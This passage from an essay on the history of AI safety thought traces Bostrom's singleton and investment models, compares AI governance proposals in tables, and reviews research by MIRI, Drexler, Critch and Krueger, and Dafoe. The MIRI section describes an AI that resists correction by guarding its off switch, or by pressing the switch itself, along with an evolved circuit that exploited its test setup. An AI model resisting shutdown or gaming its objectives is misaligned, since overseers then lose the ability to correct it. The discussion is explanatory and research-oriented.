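An obvious objection is that shares provide money but little power. Foreigners who owned 40 percent of a company would receive 40 percent of its dividends, but they could not stop the host government from seizing the company once AGI had made it valuable enough. They could only sue in that government's own courts. People too poor to invest would get nothing unless governments or charities bought shares for them. On the risk of seizure, Bostrom replies that property rights are already familiar and that many powerful people would lose money if a government ignored them. He could also point out that a state-run project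 would give foreigners even less. These answers are reasonable while governments still need investors and courts, but they would be much weaker if AGI made its owner independent of both.

The proposal shows a clear change in Bostrom's emphasis. In 2005 he offered a singleton as a remedy for problems including arms races and extreme inequality, but in 2025 he addressed those two with cross-border investment. Between those dates, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considered a global authority strong enough to overrule states, whereas the 2025 model leaves states as they are and requires only that they provide stable laws.

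He has probably not changed his mind about everything. The investment model concerns how people develop AGI, while the singleton hypothesis concerns the world order that eventually follows. Both could be right, since a company that followed every rule of the model could still build the machine that ends the rivalry between states. But in 2005 he was asking what sort of order might solve humanity's largest problems at any point in the future. He later asked which arrangement could realistically be in place when AGI arrives. If that is only a few years away, company law has a great advantage because it already exists.

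### The proposals compared

In the last column, "supremacy" and "control" stand for the two powers in Bostrom's definition.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What it forbids or pools | How anyone checks | What happens to violators | When it ends | The two powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Models that break EU rules, on the EU market | Documents and model evaluations | Fines, loss of market access | No end date; lawmakers can amend it | Neither |
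| IAEA for AI (OpenAI's leaders, 2023) | An international agency | Unsafe development or release above a threshold | Inspections, audits and tests | Not specified; the real IAEA reports to the Security Council | Not specified | Neither |
| *A Narrow Path* | National regulators, later international bodies | Superintelligence and some of its precursors | Licences and limits on computing power | Shutdown, prosecution, dissolution of companies | After at least 20 years | Neither at first; some control over AI later |
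| MIRI's draft agreement | United States and China, by consensus | Training above 10^24 FLOP and related research | Chip registers, inspections, spying | Sanctions, then sabotage or air strikes | When AI is safe enough; exit on 12 months' notice | No supremacy over its two leaders; strong control over AI elsewhere |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new US department | Superintelligence; advanced AI during a pause | Federal monitoring and approval | Up to 20 years in prison, "corporate death penalty" | Ban permanent unless repealed; pause ends with new rules | Neither |
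| MAGIC | Member states together | All advanced AI outside one joint laboratory | Left open | Left open | No end date | Possibly both, if its AI is powerful enough |
| CERN-style project | Member states, one vote each | Pools research, forbids nothing to outsiders | Members oversee the budget and work | Loss of membership | Members can leave | Neither |
| Intelsat-style project | Members, by size of stake | Pools investment and revenue | Members oversee the project | Depends on the founding agreement | Members can leave or privatise it | Neither at first; possibly both after a decisive lead |
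| MAIM | Each country for itself | Bids for dominance through AI | Spying, some openness about data centres | Sabotage, up to missile strikes | When sabotage stops working | Meant to deny supremacy to everyone |
| Open Global Investment | Company directors under a host government | Pools ownership; bans only what the host's law bans | Company law and safety regulation | The host country's courts | No end date | Neither, unless a company or its host gains a decisive lead |

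## How the idea shaped research

Treaty drafts and plans for joint laboratories grew out of research that began years earlier, and the people who began it had opinions about who would end up controlling AI. The research agendas and founders' statements only partly support the view that each opinion produced its own programme. On that view, people who expected one AI to rule worked on its values, people who expected several powers worked on cooperation, and people who feared a race between states worked on governance. A link between a belief and a programme counts as documented if the people involved stated it, and as inferred if only resemblance, timing or shared staff suggests it.

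### Getting one machine right

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) explained why the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, had concentrated on Friendly AI. They considered Bill Joy's idea of restricting dangerous technologies worldwide, but argued that a treaty would be hard to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it would give over competitors. The link between this argument and the institute's work is documented, but the argument starts from a belief about treaties. They also thought that the first AI able to do research as well as a person might become superintelligent before policy-makers could respond, and that the first self-improving AIs might shape the values of later civilisations. These claims come close to the view that there is one chance to get AI right, though they don't require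 a single ruler.

Nobody can predict everything a superintelligence will do, so Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted guarantees about its aims instead. An engineer who inspected Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could not prove that it would win, but might see that it searched for winning positions. An AI that rewrote itself would have to keep its aims through perhaps a million changes to its code without a disastrous mistake.

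MIRI released its technical research agenda on 23 December 2014 (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) described three problems: making an AI reliably pursue the goals it is given, giving it good goals, and making it cooperate with programmers who need to correct their mistakes.

Nobody can write out everything people care about, so Soares and Fallenstein wanted an AI to learn values from examples. But if the examples label happy people as good and suffering people as bad, the simplest rule that fits them may be that human-shaped things should look happy. An AI that learned this rule might build many smiling mechanical dolls. To avoid this, the AI would need to notice what its examples left open and ask about it.

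Correcting an AI is difficult because it may have reasons to resist. An AI that values staying on at 10 and being switched off at 0 will guard its off switch. If its programmers raise the value of being off to 15, it will press the switch itself. Setting both values to 10 removes both motives, but then the AI has no reason to repair the switch if it breaks. Soares and Fallenstein considered this approach, called utility indifference, only a partial solution.

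Researchers trying to keep an AI's goals stable turned to mathematical logic. An AI that designs a more intelligent successor cannot check in advance everything the successor would do, because then the successor would be no more intelligent than its designer. It might reason instead that its own thinking is sound, and that the successor's is too because it thinks in a similar way. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An AI that trusts only proofs may therefore be able to approve a successor that uses a weaker system than its own, but not one that uses the same system. Each generation would then use a weaker system than the last, and after enough generations the system could prove very little.

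MIRI worked on theory because it thought tests could not be enough. In a 2002 experiment, a program that was supposed to evolve an oscillator instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A simulation that left out radio waves would never have revealed this. In his 2015 post *MIRI's Approach*, Soares concluded that trial and error would not be enough for superintelligence. He looked for problems that people could not solve even in a much easier form. For example, nobody knew how to program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. He also wrote that AI posed an important problem of global coordination, but that MIRI did not work on it.

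Documents show that distrust of trial and error led Soares and Fallenstein to theory, and that the idea of an intelligence explosion led them to choose problems that people could not safely leave for smarter machines to solve. The influence of the idea of a single ruling AI is inferred. Their reasons would apply almost equally if ten companies each built a superintelligence, though a mistake is harder to reverse if the first machine takes over. They warned that total control of a superintelligence would create "a moral hazard of extraordinary proportions" for its operators, but mostly left that question to others.

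MIRI has since moved away from this work. It now puts policy and communications ahead of research, as a reader noted in the discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. An insider wrote in *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but "resulted in (essentially) nothing".

Other organisations work on problems similar to MIRI's old ones. The British research agency ARIA began funding work on mathematical safety guarantees in 2024, and Britain's AI Security Institute started a fund for alignment research, including theory, in 2025. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic describes the values it wants them to have and asks them not to undermine human oversight. However, a company needs its product to accept correction whether or not any AI will ever rule the world.

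### Many systems and many owners

Drexler, whose "leading force" was an early version of the decisive lead, later criticised the idea that advanced AI must be a single powerful agent. In the preface to *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that researchers were modelling advanced AI as an agent with goals, while companies were building a growing range of services, most of which did not need to be agents.

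Drexler's argument starts with AI research, which consists of many separate tasks, such as designing chips and testing models. If AI can eventually do any human task, it can do each of these. AI would then improve AI, possibly very fast, without any one machine rewriting itself. He called the result Comprehensive AI Services. A translation service, for example, might draw on more history and chemistry than any person knows and still only translate text.

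He also thought that people confused great ability with great power. As *Superintelligence* defines the term, an AI has a "superpower" such as hacking only if it is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one AI can have each superpower. An AI a thousand times better at hacking than today's experts would not have the hacking superpower if other AIs were equally good.

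Drexler rejected the plan of letting an AI with human values take control of the world. He argued that people would not agree on the values or trust the machine, and that powerful opponents might attack before it succeeded. He still wrote that his model was compatible with strong centralisation, and that fast progress with private tools could put one developer far ahead. He also imagined AI security services that would watch for physical threats and stop them regardless of what hostile actors wanted. These services closely resemble his active shields of 1986, and would come close to a singleton if they covered the whole world. The documented influence on his research on services was therefore the way companies were building AI, and he did not start from a forecast that several powers would remain.

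Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model fitted reality "quite well", although language models had developed very differently than he expected. He was right that companies would separate training an AI from selling the finished product. But a chatbot that translates, writes code and gives medical advice is much less specialised than the services he described.

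Andrew Critch and David Krueger questioned the focus on one machine more directly in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They sorted research by the number of parties involved. In "single/single" delegation, one person or group hands a task to one AI system. In "multi/multi" delegation, many groups use many systems that affect one another. In one section, they questioned whether research on the single/single case is adequate.

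Suppose two factory owners live in the same town, and each has an AI that obeys them perfectly. If both owners ask their AIs to cut costs, the AIs may pollute the town, and making either AI more obedient would not help.

Doubts about single/single delegation have a documented link to Critch and Krueger's wider programme. The programme requires only that several groups use powerful AI for a while, so someone who expects an eventual singleton could also accept it. Krueger later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, which takes these doubts further.

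Cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems and people can reach and keep agreements, took shape at about the same time. Allan Dafoe and colleagues published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* in December 2020, and a foundation dedicated to the subject followed in 2021. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* divided the dangers into conflict, collusion and failures to coordinate. That December, *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argued that general intelligence might first appear in a network of less capable agents, and that safety research had mostly assumed a single system. The paper explicitly questioned the focus on a single AI, but it discussed how AI might be built, not how many powers would rule. The subject has become more practical in 2026 because AI agents now often work in large teams.

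### Getting states to restrain one another

Dafoe also wrote *AI Governance* (2018), the research agenda that did most to define AI governance as a field. Its link to Bostrom's ideas is among the best documented. The agenda recommends the chapters of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on decisive strategic advantage and multipolar scenarios, among others, and cites the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe traced his research group, the Center for the Governance of AI, to earlier work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, "most notably with Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence".

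Dafoe described four kinds of international body. The weakest would only set safety standards. The second would also check compliance and authorise states to punish violators, and the third would be powerful enough to enforce the rules itself. The strongest would run advanced AI development as a monopoly outside the control of the great powers, much as the Acheson–Lilienthal report had proposed for dangerous nuclear work.

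In his agenda, he treated the choice between a singleton and its alternatives as an open research question. He asked whether one or more competitors might safely "stabilise" the world without the others' agreement, and what would make a "candidate world hegemon" acceptable. He wrote that safety might be possible in a cooperating multipolar world but might also require "concentration of power and authority".

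Dafoe thought AI met few of the usual conditions for a successful agreement. Countries would struggle to define and verify compliance, and a country that kept its promises might be unable to protect itself from one that cheated. He took some hope from relations between China and the West, which he considered more cooperative than those in other arms races. That view was reasonable in 2018 but has been harder to defend since the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022.

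He also hoped that technical research could make verification easier. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed a way to verify large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a full record of the run. Inspectors would then repeat short stretches of the training to check that the results matched the snapshots. They would also track who owned the chips, because a developer could otherwise train a forbidden model on chips the inspectors didn't know about.

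The link from Dafoe's agenda to this kind of work is partly inferred. He asked how outsiders could verify an agreement and mentioned computing power as something governments might restrict, but he did not make it the main thing to monitor. The link is more plausible because two people he thanked for their help, Miles Brundage and Cullen O'Keefe, were among the many contributors to *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024), a study of how governments could use chips to regulate AI.

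Verification research has remained active in 2025 and 2026, partly because MIRI joined it. MIRI once chose to work on Friendly AI because a treaty would be hard to enforce, but it now needs ways to enforce one.

### Other explanations for the shift

While beliefs about who will hold power changed between 2014 and 2026, deep learning also became the main way of building AI, rich donors began to fund safety research, and large companies and governments took up the subject.

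Deep learning led MIRI to write a new research agenda less than two years after its original one. In it, Taylor (2016) set out eight research areas for advanced machine-learning systems and noted that many already interested the wider machine-learning community. Yudkowsky still expected the first superintelligence to take over, and the new agenda kept the older aims of giving an AI good objectives and limiting the damage from mistakes.

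The evidence that funders shaped this research is mixed. Dafoe (2018), in *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, thanked the Open Philanthropy Project, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute for supporting his group, which would presumably have been smaller without them. But Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest donor, began funding MIRI in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. At least in the early years, funding may have affected how many people worked on a question more than which questions they asked.

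Governments probably had their largest effect on research into chips. The export controls of 2022 gave officials an immediate reason to ask where chips were and who was using them. Deep learning mattered too, because its most capable systems can't be trained on an ordinary computer, and monitoring chips would be of little use if they could.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
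| People changed their minds about who will hold power | They revise their forecasts first and change their research afterwards | MIRI changed its research twice without giving up the idea that the first superintelligence would take over |
| Deep learning | People with different forecasts change their methods at about the same time | Both Taylor and Drexler responded to machine learning |
| New funders | Topics change after grants, and change back when the money stops | Governance research grew with grants, but MIRI received money for work its funder doubted |
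| Companies and governments | Research moves toward things they can use or enforce | Research on chips grew after the export controls |

Published agendas cannot show whether ideas or funding determined what researchers studied, because people usually give intellectual reasons for what they do. It would help to have dated private forecasts, which would show whether a researcher changed her mind before or after changing her topic, and rejected grant applications, which would show what people wanted to study before a funder made its choice. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 provides a natural test, because it suddenly ended a fund that had promised large sums for AI safety and related causes. If funding determined the topics, researchers who lost their grants should have moved to other subjects more often than similar researchers who kept theirs.

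On present evidence, the early researchers seem to have worried about advanced AI at all because of their beliefs, while technology explains much about their later methods. It is least certain how much the idea of a singleton itself mattered, since someone who had never heard of it could still worry that an AI would learn the wrong goal or that two countries would race to develop AI.

### Community and ancestry

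Sociologists have looked for causes in the field's social life as well as its arguments. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a community that grows through web forums and career advice and produces knowledge through forecasting, research and prize competitions. Its members bring the same mixture of moral convictions and technical claims to their work in companies, universities and policy groups.

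Dafoe's acknowledgements fit this description. He thanked the early theorists Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Soares and Shulman, along with Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found Open Philanthropy, a major funder, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded and led Anthropic, a leading AI company. But acknowledgements in any small field look similar, and the list does not show that these people agreed with each other.

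In *The TESCREAL bundle*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements that runs from transhumanism and Extropianism to effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. They argue that these movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics and now drive the attempt to build AGI. They would prefer narrow systems with a defined purpose, which engineers can test. The criticism comes partly from a former insider, since Torres had argued for a supersingleton five years earlier.

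Bell and Taillandier's history also supports this ancestry, but the ancestry explains the race to AGI less well. A company can want AGI for the enormous profits it expects, and a government can want it for military advantage, even if the people involved have never read transhumanists such as Huxley. The recommendation of narrow, testable systems is a good engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history, so people who admire the transhumanists could accept it too.

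Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, makes the strongest accusation, calling the effective altruism movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". In 2002 James Hughes advised fellow transhumanists that they would win more support if they stressed safety and fairness. Gleiberman argues that transhumanists followed this advice, replacing Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI" with the more respectable "AI safety", and that they protected a technology from criticism by admitting its dangers.

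Gleiberman also points to a 2003 paper in which Bostrom estimated that colonising space one second sooner could allow more than 10^29 additional human lives. He concluded that preventing extinction was far more important than speed, because extinction would rule out all future lives. She sees this argument as a link between promoting new technologies and promoting their safety.

The change of language is easier to document than the motive for it. Yudkowsky was writing about the dangers of AI before Hughes gave his advice. If safety were mainly a way to protect superintelligence from criticism, it would be odd for MIRI to campaign for a treaty that forbids building it. Gleiberman could answer that most supporters of a pause still hope to build superintelligence eventually. That is probably true of many of them, but people who want to wait decades for better evidence of safety are not simply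 promoting the technology.

*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a conference paper that its author reposted in February 2026, connects AI speculation with science fiction, religion and the interests of technology companies. Grba complains that existential risk researchers prefer hypothetical AI disasters to dangers supported by much more evidence. He also argues that some of their scenarios assume any intelligent actor will try to dominate, because evolution made humans and other animals use intelligence that way.

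This last criticism misses the main argument, because Soares and Fallenstein explicitly denied that an AI would share the human lust for power and relied instead on Omohundro's argument about resources. Grba is more convincing when he says that writers on alignment treat human values as if they were compatible. The 2014 agenda discussed whose values an AI should serve mostly in a footnote and a few general remarks. Dafoe took conflict between groups much more seriously in his agenda, but admitted that his section on ideal governance was the least developed.

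The usual reply to such criticism is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Johannes Kepler looked for mathematical laws of planetary motion partly because he believed God had built the heavens on harmonious proportions, and astronomers still use the laws he found. Whether a six-month lead in AI would let anyone rule the world depends on factors such as growth rates and nuclear deterrence, which the Extropians' beliefs do not affect.

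Origins can still affect how much weight other people should give to the field's agreement. Suppose that a researcher judging some claim is right 70 percent of the time, and that the claim initially seems as likely to be true as false. If ten researchers reach the same conclusion independently, the odds in its favour are

(0.7 / 0.3)^10 ≈ 4,800 to 1

If all ten adopted the opinion of one book, and its author is also right 70 percent of the time, the odds that they are right are only about 2.3 to 1. The odds for this field are somewhere in between, because its members read the same few works but also argued about them at length. Drexler and Hanson, for example, knew the early theorists' arguments well and still rejected important parts of them.
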